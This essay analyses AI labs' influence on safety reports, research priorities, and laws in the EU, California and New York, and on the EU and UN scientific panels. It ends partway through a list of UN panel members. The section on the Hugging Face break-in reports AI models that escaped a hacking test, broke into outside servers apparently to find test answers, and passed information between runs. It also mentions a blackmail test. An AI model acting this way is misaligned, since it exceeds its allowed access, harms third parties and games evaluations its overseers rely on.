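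Companies supply a minority of this section's references, but the section relies on them for its claims about what the leading chatbots can do. Many of the academic papers are about medicine, protein design or ways to stop people from ordering dangerous DNA. The graph showing that models have approached or passed expert performance on relevant tests is based on four documents, all from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Of the 17 references from frontier labs, 11 are system cards, model cards or announcements about company policy and safeguards, and only six are research papers.

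The three references from governments and the World Health Organization concern a British competition in microbial forensics, American work on detecting bioterrorism, and a resolution on laboratory safety. None reports a test of an AI model. Britain had withheld its 2024 biology findings, and the American institute's published results covered models that others had since surpassed. If government testers published even brief summaries of their biology results, the writers could depend less on system cards.

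### The labs' share of safety research

Companies influence the wider research literature more than the count of references suggests. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, and classed 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. They compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. They divided credit for joint papers by each institution's share of the authors, so if two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company got half a paper and half its citations.

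The universities produced 3,578 papers across all generative AI research, with 78,858 citations, an average of 22 per paper. The companies produced 1,527 papers with 119,845 citations, an average of 78. The universities also wrote more papers on safety and reliability, 438 to the companies' 255, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for this work than any of the six universities.

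The comparison leaves out universities in other countries, including Montreal, Oxford and Tsinghua, where Bengio and several of the report's other contributors work. It also depends on an AI model that sorted the papers into categories by title and abstract. But Strauss and colleagues note that their data seem to lack an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations, so the companies' lead may be larger than it looks. Citations measure attention rather than quality, and researchers will cite a popular training method whether or not it makes models safer.

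Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, the kind of company document that the report's biology section uses most. Their study still helps explain what sources the report's writers have to choose from. Writers looking for influential papers on how to test or train models will find many from the labs, but they will find hardly any research on copyright. The five companies had published the equivalent of two papers on it in five years, and the six universities three.

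Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with the high-risk areas that Strauss and colleagues searched for. The low university figure is a problem for one of the study's main arguments, that commercial incentives lead companies to neglect the harms of AI products in use, such as misinformation, bad medical advice and copyright violations. Their case is stronger on bias, which academic researchers study much more than companies do. They also point out that companies keep the records of how people use their products, so academics who want to study real-world harms often lack the data.

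### The narrowing of the 2026 edition

The 2025 edition had separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm. Bengio and colleagues dropped these subjects in 2026 to focus on "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI's capabilities. The contents list also no longer includes sections on the concentration of the AI market in a few companies or the gap between countries in AI research, although they do not mention these in their note explaining the change. They added a section on human autonomy, which covers overreliance on AI and the effects of AI companions.

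Bengio writes in the 2026 foreword that the report's scope is narrow because a careful review is most useful where uncertainty is greatest, and because a narrower report complements other work, including that of the UN's scientific panel on AI, which he co-chairs. The panel's preliminary report covered subjects including human rights and the environment, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio and colleagues also cite the Bletchley Declaration's emphasis on frontier AI, though they acknowledge that the declaration recognised fairness, privacy and human rights too.

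Critics of the labs could read the change less generously. Strauss and colleagues wrote before it and were discussing research rather than this report, but their argument also applies here. They argue that companies prefer to study dangers that lie inside a model and can show up in tests before release, because harms from products already on sale expose them to lawsuits. They counted nearly 30 copyright suits against AI developers. A frontier lab would probably prefer that governments read less about both copyright and market concentration. Tim O'Reilly, a co-author, heads a publishing company and so has an interest in copyright too.

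The labs may have had a motive for the change, but that is not evidence that they caused it. Bengio says the change followed "extensive consultation", but the 2026 edition does not record who took part or what they wanted. Three facts make it less likely that the labs were the main cause.

- Four of the five large developers that reviewed the 2026 edition had also reviewed the 2025 edition, and all the dropped subjects had survived that review.
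- Bengio was already concerned mainly with losing control of AI when testifying to the Senate in 2023, so the new focus suits the chair's own priorities.
- The 2026 edition is still uncomfortable for the labs. It covers job losses, false information, dependence on chatbots and safeguards that users can get round, and it says that developers have incentives to keep important information secret.

This case does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for demonstrating capture, but the record does not rule out influence. The writers' choice would look more like the result of company influence if several companies had asked for a narrower scope during the consultation and civil society groups had asked for the opposite. Only the consultation responses could show whether that happened.

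The writers could realistically have kept short sections on the old subjects, updating the evidence and referring readers to other assessments for detail. This would have made a long document longer, but it would have given officials current evidence on bias and copyright alongside evidence on biological weapons. The UN panel's preliminary report did not appear until July 2026, five months later, and copyright is not among the subjects that Xinhua lists.

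### Company researchers at Singapore

Company researchers had a more direct role in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) than in the International AI Safety Report, where companies only comment on drafts. The Consensus came out of a conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025 and sets out which AI safety problems researchers should work on. Its list of more than 100 contributors, from 11 countries, includes researchers from AI developers, universities, governments and civil society.

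The labs' ideas were also in the participants' starting material. The organisers combined proposals from the International AI Safety Report with a dozen other lists of research priorities, three of them from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Others came from the British institute, NIST and academic researchers. Participants then commented in writing and in person over several rounds, and the final document was meant to contain points of broad agreement.

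Seeking broad agreement gives each large group of participants some power to keep an idea out. Bengio's report can include a sentence even if a company reviewer objects to it, but a point that many company researchers opposed at the Singapore meeting would have been hard to describe as a consensus. This does not show that company researchers blocked anything. They may well have agreed with the academics, since lab safety researchers often come from the same university departments and share many of the same interests.

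The companies also had different stakes in the Singapore document, which recommends research and does not assess whether any company's model is dangerous. A lab gains little by weakening it, but could gain if public money went to problems the lab wanted solved. The lab's staff are also worth inviting because they know those problems, including which methods have failed on the largest models.

The organisers produced a new version, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, in August 2026. Its contributors include staff of the British institute, the EU's AI Office and Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed Chinese laboratory. Stephen Clare, one of the two lead writers of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, also contributed.

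### Bommasani's case for a consensus process

Bommasani thinks governments need a way to get scientists to agree on what the evidence about AI means, and that neither the International AI Safety Report nor the AI summits can provide it. Bommasani distinguishes this task from producing evidence and from collecting and summarising it. In Bommasani's view, the report is the best available summary and should remain one, but it already takes more than a hundred people many months, and settling disagreements as well would be too much. Bommasani considers the summits too political, noting that US Vice-President Kamala Harris came to the first one to discuss the full range of AI risks, while her successor, J. D. Vance, told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

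Bommasani's candidate is NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, which more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. The model is the IPCC, whose process is more formal than that of Bengio's report in several ways:

- Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau of scientists selects authors for their expertise while balancing regions, genders and disciplines.
- Authors must declare conflicts of interest at the start.
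- Authors seek agreement through discussion rather than votes. Where they can't agree, they describe their uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical likelihoods, and they attach dissenting comments.
- Governments edit the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science.

The last step gives governments a reason to stand by the findings. It would also give frontier labs another way to influence the text, since they could lobby a friendly government for different wording. Bengio's process avoids this risk because governments only advise, but that also makes the result easier for them to ignore.

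Bommasani proposes three trials before NeurIPS commits itself: a year-round working group, a special track for AI policy papers, and conference debates with surveys of researchers before and after. The trials would address technical questions on which laws already depend, such as which tests of a model's abilities regulators can rely on and where to set the threshold above which a law applies. The threshold could be based, for example, on the computing power used in training, which some researchers think works well and others consider a poor guide to risk.

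Bommasani expects some researchers to object that policy is outside NeurIPS's scope, and replies that the conference already publishes papers on AI policy and has widened its scope many times. Bommasani expects others to say that AI researchers disagree too much, since some think machines will replace all human labour within a few years and others see AI as an ordinary technology. The reply is that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely at first, and that people with opposite forecasts can still agree on how to measure something.

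Bommasani acknowledges a drawback to seeking consensus. Critics of the IPCC say it focuses on outcomes that scientists can agree to quantify and plays down extreme possibilities. AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, so a consensus process might weaken the warnings about biological weapons and loss of control that Bengio and many lab safety researchers have tried to get governments to hear.

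The proposal is weakest on industry influence. AI companies employ many NeurIPS attendees and some of its organizers, and they provide much of its funding. Bommasani believes the conference can manage this much as it handles conflicts of interest in peer review. But those rules mainly keep people from judging the work of colleagues and collaborators. They don't deal with a vote or survey in which a large share of the participants work for companies that the result will affect. A threshold based on computing power, for instance, determines which companies must obey a law.

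Excluding company researchers would remove many of the people who know most about large models. Instead, NeurIPS could survey researchers, ask where they work, and publish the answers from company and university researchers separately. If the two groups gave similar answers about which tests to trust, officials could worry less about who employed the respondents. Where the answers differed, officials would know which questions to put to people without a stake in the answers.

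## How company safety frameworks entered law in the EU, California and New York

The International AI Safety Report cites the labs' documents, and legislators have made one kind, the safety framework, compulsory. One lab wrote the first for its own use in 2023, and by 2025 laws in the EU, California and New York required developers to have one. Governments largely let developers keep setting their own danger thresholds, and argued mostly about who would check the results.

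### The first frameworks

ARC Evals, the non-profit evaluator that later became METR, worked on the idea in 2023 and discussed it with AI companies. Anthropic published the first full version that September, under the name "responsible scaling policy". It borrowed the numbered levels that biologists use for laboratories handling dangerous germs, and worked roughly like this:

1. Anthropic placed its existing models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks did, or if it showed early signs of acting on its own.
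2. Staff would test for these abilities during training, each time the effective computing power had grown fourfold.
3. A model that reached level 3 would need tighter security and stronger safeguards.
4. If those were not ready, Anthropic would pause.

No law at the time required anything so strict, but Anthropic wrote the thresholds, ran the tests and judged the results itself. The scheme was also in ARC Evals' interest, since a lab that promises to test for dangerous abilities needs people who can run the tests. OpenAI published its own framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

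Days later, at a summit in Seoul, companies promised governments that they would publish similar frameworks, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Nobody had the power to punish a company that broke its promise. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, 20 leading companies signed. CSIS compared the Seoul text with eight other frameworks, bills and laws, and found it among the lightest. It thinks officials probably negotiated the wording with the companies in the weeks before the summit.

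### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but leaves the detail to a code of practice. Signing the code is voluntary and gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. Companies that don't sign have to show this by other means.

The European Commission's AI Office opened the drafting to nearly a thousand participants from companies, universities and civil society, and put independent chairs and vice-chairs in charge of the text. Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. One of his vice-chairs was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had been the only frontier AI researcher in his British department when Hogarth arrived. Rishi Bommasani was a vice-chair of the group on transparency and copyright. The chairs published three drafts and completed the final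 text in July 2025.

Model providers also had a series of separate workshops with the chairs, which most participants did not. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that track lobbying, complained that this gave the companies privileged access, while civil society groups were limited to written comments and brief contributions to large online meetings. They argued that the companies had used their access to weaken the text, notably on risks to fundamental rights, which the third draft left largely to companies' discretion.

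When the Commission invited participants in 2024, it had said the chairs needed to hear from model providers in more detail because the code was meant for them. It had also said the AI Office would share minutes of the workshops with everyone taking part. This is a reasonable case for holding the workshops, since a voluntary code is of little use if no one signs it, and only the developers could tell the chairs whether a proposed test was practical. But the companies could also threaten not to sign, which gave them bargaining power that no human rights group had. And even if the minutes recorded what a company asked for, they might not show which sentences a chair later changed as a result.

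The finished code was stricter than anything American states enacted that year. It requires a company to have outside evaluators test a model unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The Act's default threshold for systemic risk is 10^25 computing operations in training, a tenth of the American figure, so it covers more models. CSIS also found that the EU covers a wider set of harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. Meta refused to sign the code. Privileged access may have helped the companies, but the code was still stricter than the one they had written for themselves in Seoul, perhaps because the Act had already set a minimum that the chairs could not go below.

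### Anthropic, SB 1047 and the veto

California's first attempt was SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It too would have required each developer to write a safety protocol, but it left much less to the developer's discretion. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis of the next bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes SB 1047's terms. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to be able to shut a model down completely, hire an outside auditor and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The penalty for a first offence that caused harm could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for a repeat offence. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *California's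 SB 53*.

In July 2024 Anthropic told Wiener that it would support the bill if he changed it. The company wanted the state to punish developers mainly after a catastrophe, taking into account the quality of their safety protocols, rather than enforce detailed rules beforehand. It also wanted him to drop a proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. In August Wiener removed the division but kept a smaller board, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but that Anthropic was not certain.

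A lab asked for specific changes to the bill and a legislator made several of them, which is clearer evidence of influence than anything in the Senate hearings. The changes still did not win the lab's enthusiastic support. OpenAI opposed the bill even after the changes, though more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies urged Newsom to sign it.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that it could give the public a false sense of security, because small specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones it covered. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do. He cited the US AI Safety Institute's work as an example. He asked a group of experts for advice the same day.

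### The governor's working group

Three people led the group: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. None worked for a frontier lab, but Chayes had spent more than two decades at Microsoft, and Li was running World Labs, an AI start-up she had co-founded. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, and World Labs' investors included Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had campaigned against the bill.

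In an update that December, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2024) said its output was the co-leads' own scholarly work and did not represent the positions of their institutions. The statement made clear whose opinions these were but did not disclose any shareholdings or company roles, which would have been more useful for judging the opinions.

Cuéllar's tie to Anthropic came later, in January 2026, when the company announced his appointment to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. He left the trust later that year to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, in charge of its relations with governments. The company's announcement mentions his work for California among his qualifications. Nothing suggests that he expected either job while the group was writing, and many employers would have wanted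 a former justice of California's Supreme Court. But officials cannot know where an independent expert they appoint will be working a year later.

The group's conclusions did not obviously reflect its leaders' ties. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) endorsed no bill but recommended that companies disclose how they assess and reduce risk, that the state collect incident reports, and that independent experts be able to test models. It compared the labs with tobacco companies, which had known that smoking caused cancer and concealed it. It also lists outside academics with very different views, including Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, and Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of exaggerated claims about AI.

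The labs supplied part of the evidence, and it strengthened the case for regulation. Between the draft in March 2025 and the final version in June, the group concluded that evidence of models helping novices with weapons had grown, citing the companies' own reports of jumps in ability. Jonathan Mehta Stein, who led a group campaigning for laws on AI and elections, had a different complaint. He told CalMatters, which covers the state's politics, that the draft mostly advised legislators to wait and see, which could stall bills on harms that were already well documented.

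### What SB 53 gained and lost

In July 2025, Wiener used the group's recommendations to expand a smaller bill, SB 53. By then Anthropic had published its own proposal for a transparency law, which CSIS says the company explicitly meant to inform such debates. Wiener's bill at first went further than Anthropic's proposal and would have required independent audits from 2030. He narrowed it before the final votes that September "to address opposition concerns", according to the committee's analysis.

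| Provision | Earlier version of SB 53 | After the September amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Dropped |
| Annual revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Employees only |
| Some types of safety incident | Reportable without actual harm | Reportable only if harm results |
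| Updating who the law covers | Attorney general could make rules | A state department advises the legislature |

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The changes helped different companies. Raising the revenue threshold helped smaller developers but not OpenAI or Anthropic, which both earned far more. Ending mandatory audits helped every large lab. Several trade associations objected to having a size rule at all. They pointed to DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with a powerful model, and quoted the working group's own warning against such thresholds.

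According to the analysis, dropping contractors removed whistleblower protection from outside testers such as hired red-teamers and auditors. Employees are protected only if their job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Most lab safety researchers would probably qualify, but an engineer who came across the same problem might not. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that critics had wanted stronger safeguards.

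Even so, legislators added a good deal that the labs had not promised at Seoul. Apart from protecting whistleblowers, SB 53 does the following:

- It makes developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.
- Large developers must send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which may never reach the public.
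- A company breaks the law if it makes a materially false statement about those risks, or if it fails to follow its own framework.
- The state will plan a public computing cluster, CalCompute, so that academics can do research that now requires a company's hardware.

CSIS's comparison suggests that Anthropic's 2025 proposal also protected whistleblowers, but Wiener had put that protection in SB 1047 a year earlier. The trade associations objected to the protection, arguing that existing employment law was enough and that one industry should not have special rules.

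A company can weaken its duty to follow its framework by rewriting the framework. It has to publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change, but the state cannot reject it. Companies also have a reason to promise less, because a cautious lab that sets a low threshold could be fined for breaching it, while a careless lab that sets a high one may never reach it.

Anthropic supported the amended bill. In a letter to the committee, it argued that SB 53 would formalise practices that it and other labs already followed, and would remove the competitive incentive to cut back on them. The committee's evidence on dangers came from more varied sources than the bill's provisions did. On biological and chemical weapons, its analysis cites a classroom exercise at MIT and an experiment with drug-design software. On loss of control, it relies partly on OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards,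 including the blackmail test that Clark had described to Congress three months earlier.

### New York follows California

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 had reached its final form. The version it passed would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to California's committee. An early version also required outside evaluation, which CSIS says met fierce opposition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December with amendments that brought it much closer to California's law (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). The signed version does not require outside evaluation, and its maximum fines are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

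| | Seoul commitments (2024) | EU code (2025) | California's SB 53 (2025) | New York's RAISE Act (as signed, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the danger thresholds | Each company | Each company, for risks that include four named in the code | Each company | Each company |
| Who checks | No one with legal power | EU AI Office, plus outside evaluators in many cases | Attorney general enforces; outside evaluation optional | A new state office and the attorney general; outside evaluation optional |
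| What the public sees | The framework | Summaries where needed; full documents go to the AI Office | The framework and a report on each new model, with redactions | The framework and a report on each new model |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | None | Depends on severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | None | 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher (under the AI Act) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

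The first row hardly varies, but the penalties do. A company with €10 billion in annual sales could owe €300 million in Europe for a breach that would cost it $1 million in California. Senator Scott Wiener's 2025 press release *What They Are Saying* stresses an advantage on the American side: companies must post their frameworks publicly, not just send them to an agency. However, California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and so does New York, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

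New York was still building its oversight capacity in late 2026. Its AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). In November the office opened a portal where large developers must register by 1 January 2027, when the RAISE Act takes effect, and the attorney general set up a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). A new office with few staff will find it hard to question a safety framework written by the people who built the model.

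### The hearing after the Hugging Face break-in

The first big test of California's law came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of two models, with their usual safeguards reduced or off, when the models escaped the test environment. They broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions over about four days. Anthropic searched its records and found three cases of its models entering real organisations' systems during tests.

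Two State Assembly committees held a joint hearing on 10 August. Staff gave members a background paper, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), which relied heavily on the two companies' accounts of their own accidents. It also used Hugging Face's analysis, as reported by Politico, and the British institute's evaluation of Mythos.

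The first witnesses were John Lindsay, who works on security and global affairs at OpenAI, and Kyla Guru, a cyber threats policy manager on the Anthropic team that tests models and builds safeguards. They were closer to the technical work than the chief executives who had testified to the Senate in 2023. The transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026) shows them explaining details that an outsider would have struggled to work out. Guru explained that a contractor had left a test connected to the internet, although the instructions told Claude that it had no connection. Lindsay listed the conditions that together let OpenAI's models out, including an improvised channel through which separate test runs passed information to each other.

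Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, then asked who should be liable when a model commits what would be a crime if a person did it. Neither witness answered. Lindsay said he was not a policy expert, and Guru offered a follow-up from a colleague who handled policy. Guru suggested that the law's computing threshold might be too high, since one of the models in Anthropic's incidents fell below the frontier. She also called for safety tests before the release of powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Anthropic had a reasonable security argument for these tests, but the burden would fall mostly on its competitors.

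An expert at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a federal research centre, later gave members a view of open-weight models that they had not heard from the two labs. He agreed that the models were risky, because nobody can withdraw them or stop users from removing their safeguards. But he explained that power companies and classified laboratories need models that run without an internet connection. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in, the safeguards on the leading commercial models blocked it from analysing the attack, so it used a Chinese open-weight model.

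Lindsay told members that OpenAI was not marking its own homework in the investigation, a phrase Sunak had used in 2023. CrowdStrike, a security firm, and Redwood Research, a non-profit, were conducting reviews. METR, an evaluator that had helped to invent safety frameworks, also seems to have been examining how one of them had failed, though the transcript has "META". It was still working at a company's invitation.

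The state had no legal right to any of this information. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold and that officials knew about these incidents because the companies had disclosed them voluntarily. Bauer-Kahan said that the law left "gaping holes" and that the state would probably learn more from OpenAI's promised report than it could through SB 53. This is partly because of a September 2025 amendment, which made a loss of control reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody at Hugging Face was hurt. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener has since called the omission a mistake.

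The labs were also offering help to the state. Guru said California's security staff had used Anthropic's models to find 40 vulnerabilities, and Lindsay said OpenAI had offered several states up to $1 million in free use of its models. Assembly member Jeff Gonzalez asked both companies to "tell me what you need from me". Guru wanted support for organisations that could build realistic tests, and for operators of critical systems to join Anthropic's programme for verified defenders. Both ideas could make Californians safer, and the second would also bring Anthropic more users.

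Twelve days later, OpenAI was publicly asking California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had originally opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It may have learned from the accident, or seen that stricter rules were coming and wanted to help write them.

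On 3 September, the main sponsors of the laws in New York, Illinois and California asked the labs to negotiate a joint agreement on the pace of AI development that third parties could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). Their reasons were the "technical expertise and the moral responsibility" of the labs, and they admitted that AI would probably advance faster than governments could act. They insisted that the agreement would not replace legislation, but legislators who had passed the country's strongest AI safety laws were again asking companies to write the rules first, three years after Anthropic's first policy.

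### Codification or capture

Legislators started from company frameworks because they had little else to start from. Altman had proposed licences to the Senate in 2023 and Russell had proposed recalls, but an agency would have needed tests and thresholds to decide which models to license or recall. The labs, with help from evaluators such as METR, had written the most detailed ones available. Wiener's office said that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out the law, defends the approach on similar grounds. Companies hold much of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own practices and requires them to disclose evidence that may support better rules later.

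The history of SB 1047 supports this explanation. OpenAI opposed that bill, which also centred on a safety protocol written by the developer. Lobbying is a poor explanation for the idea's presence, since both the strict bill and the mild one contained it. The same experts also brought the idea to different jurisdictions. Bommasani worked on the EU code, the California report and the International AI Safety Report, and Marta Ziosi, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, was a vice-chair for the EU code.

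Lobbying explains more about what legislators took out. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals failed, while those that mirrored industry practice became law. The removal of audits from SB 53 comes closer to Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture than anything in the congressional hearings or the International AI Safety Report. The working group's argument for independent evaluation supplies an account of the public interest, and the committee's analysis attributes the bill's narrowing to opposition.

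The case for capture is weaker because the audits would not have begun until 2030, so dropping them changed nothing in the short run. Newsom had also already vetoed one bill, which gave Wiener a reason to cut whatever might provoke another veto, whoever was lobbying. The trade associations' final letter does not settle the question, because they wrote it after the audits had been dropped and objected to other things. If this was capture, it was weak capture, since California still gets more information than it would with no law.

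Lab safety researchers had little visible part in the bargaining over these laws, but people like them had already influenced the laws by shaping the original company frameworks. Trade associations, executives and policy staff did most of the recorded lobbying over penalties and audits.

Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, shows that legislators could have kept the audits. It requires outside evaluation, according to CSIS, and takes effect in 2027. Many of the same companies will then have to show Illinois auditors the frameworks that California lets them check themselves. If the auditors find failures that the companies left out of their reports to California, legislators will have some measure of what was lost through the September amendments.

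## The EU and UN scientific panels

The new laws in Europe, California and New York leave officials to judge safety documents that AI companies write about themselves. The EU and the UN have each appointed a panel of scientists meant to advise governments independently of those companies, and both panels began work in 2026. Members of the EU panel, which helps enforce the AI Act, are not allowed to work for an AI provider. The UN panel summarises research for all governments, and several of its members work for companies.

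### Who may sit on the EU panel

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows the scientific panel up to 60 members, who apply through an open call and serve renewable two-year terms. If enough suitable people apply, each EU country has between one and three members, as do Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. At least four-fifths of the panel must come from these countries.

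During their term, members may not be employed by a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also declare any other interest that could compromise their independence or reasonably be seen to do so, including the interests of close family. The Commission must publish these declarations, and members must update them when their circumstances change. The AI Office can dismiss anyone who breaks the rules.

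The ban applies only during an expert's term. The regulation does not require a gap between leaving a lab and joining the panel, or between leaving the panel and joining a lab. Miles Brundage, a panel member, used to work at OpenAI. The ban also refers to the expert's own job and contracts, so on a plain reading it allows someone whose employer needs the labs' cooperation. Charlotte Stix, another member, was working at the evaluator Apollo Research when she helped write the 2026 International AI Safety Report.

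The European Commission appointed all 60 members on 1 June 2026. According to the Commission, most work in academia and the rest in bodies linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society. The panel nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

According to Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, three members of the EU panel, including the chair, are academics at its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and two more are former members of the centre. The EU limits how many panel members can share a nationality but not how many can share an employer, and these five all have different nationalities. Colleagues may well share opinions about which risks matter most, although working at the same centre is not a financial conflict of interest.

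Yoshua Bengio, also a member, chairs the International AI Safety Report, led one of the groups that drafted the EU code of practice, and co-chairs the UN panel. If these bodies agree about a risk, officials should not treat their conclusions as entirely independent.

### Alerts and questions to the companies

The EU panel's main power is to issue a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose model. The regulation and *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) describe how these alerts work.

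1. Members suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. They can start preparing an alert without waiting for the AI Office to ask.
2. A majority of the panel, 31 of the 60 members, votes to send it.
3. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act or to close the alert.
4. If it acts, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model or require the company to take safety measures. It can also classify the model as a systemic risk, which brings extra duties to reduce risks and report serious incidents.

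The panel can require officials to consider a danger but not to act on it. It can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company if at least a third of its members support the request. The AI Office can refuse the request after weighing the company's trade secrets. If the request succeeds, only the member leading the task and up to two colleagues may see what the company sends. On a full panel, the other 57 members would have to rely on what those three could tell them.

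On 9 October, within months of its appointment, the panel held a special meeting about the incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their tests. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to both companies. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to say when models had breached containment, whether this had affected the EU and what they had changed since. California's officials knew about the same incidents only because the companies had volunteered the information.

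It is less certain what the EU can do with the answers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. Questions from independent scientists will also achieve little if nobody can check the replies. In an open letter summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), three civil society groups, supported by researchers including Stuart Russell, complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

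The panel was still deciding the scope of its initial work on evaluations, cyberattacks, manipulation, weapons and loss of control when it first met in person on 23 November. The Commission's account of that meeting does not mention any alerts.

### The UN panel's rules and members

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, so they do not represent an employer or a country. They produce a yearly summary of research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and can issue shorter briefs on particular subjects. Their work must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it, and must exclude military uses of AI.

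Candidates had to disclose any financial, professional or personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The resolution does not require the UN to publish these disclosures. It encourages governments, companies and foundations to fund the panel, and says these contributions should be public.

No more than two members of the UN panel can share a nationality or an affiliation. A June draft from the United Nations (2025) limited only shared nationality, and the 17 July draft limited only shared affiliation. The final text limits both. Tech Policy Press published a warning that the limits could exclude world-class experts. The limits most affect the United States, where most of the frontier labs are. The panel's two Americans are both university professors.

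More than 2,600 people applied to join the UN panel. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed the applications, the Inquirer reports, and the secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed a list of 40. The General Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Trump administration objected that the selection had not been transparent. In March the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

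The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists six people with senior jobs at sizeable technology firms or a bank.

| Member | Nationality | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Joëlle Barral | French | Leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind |
| Maximilian Nickel | German | Research director at Meta |
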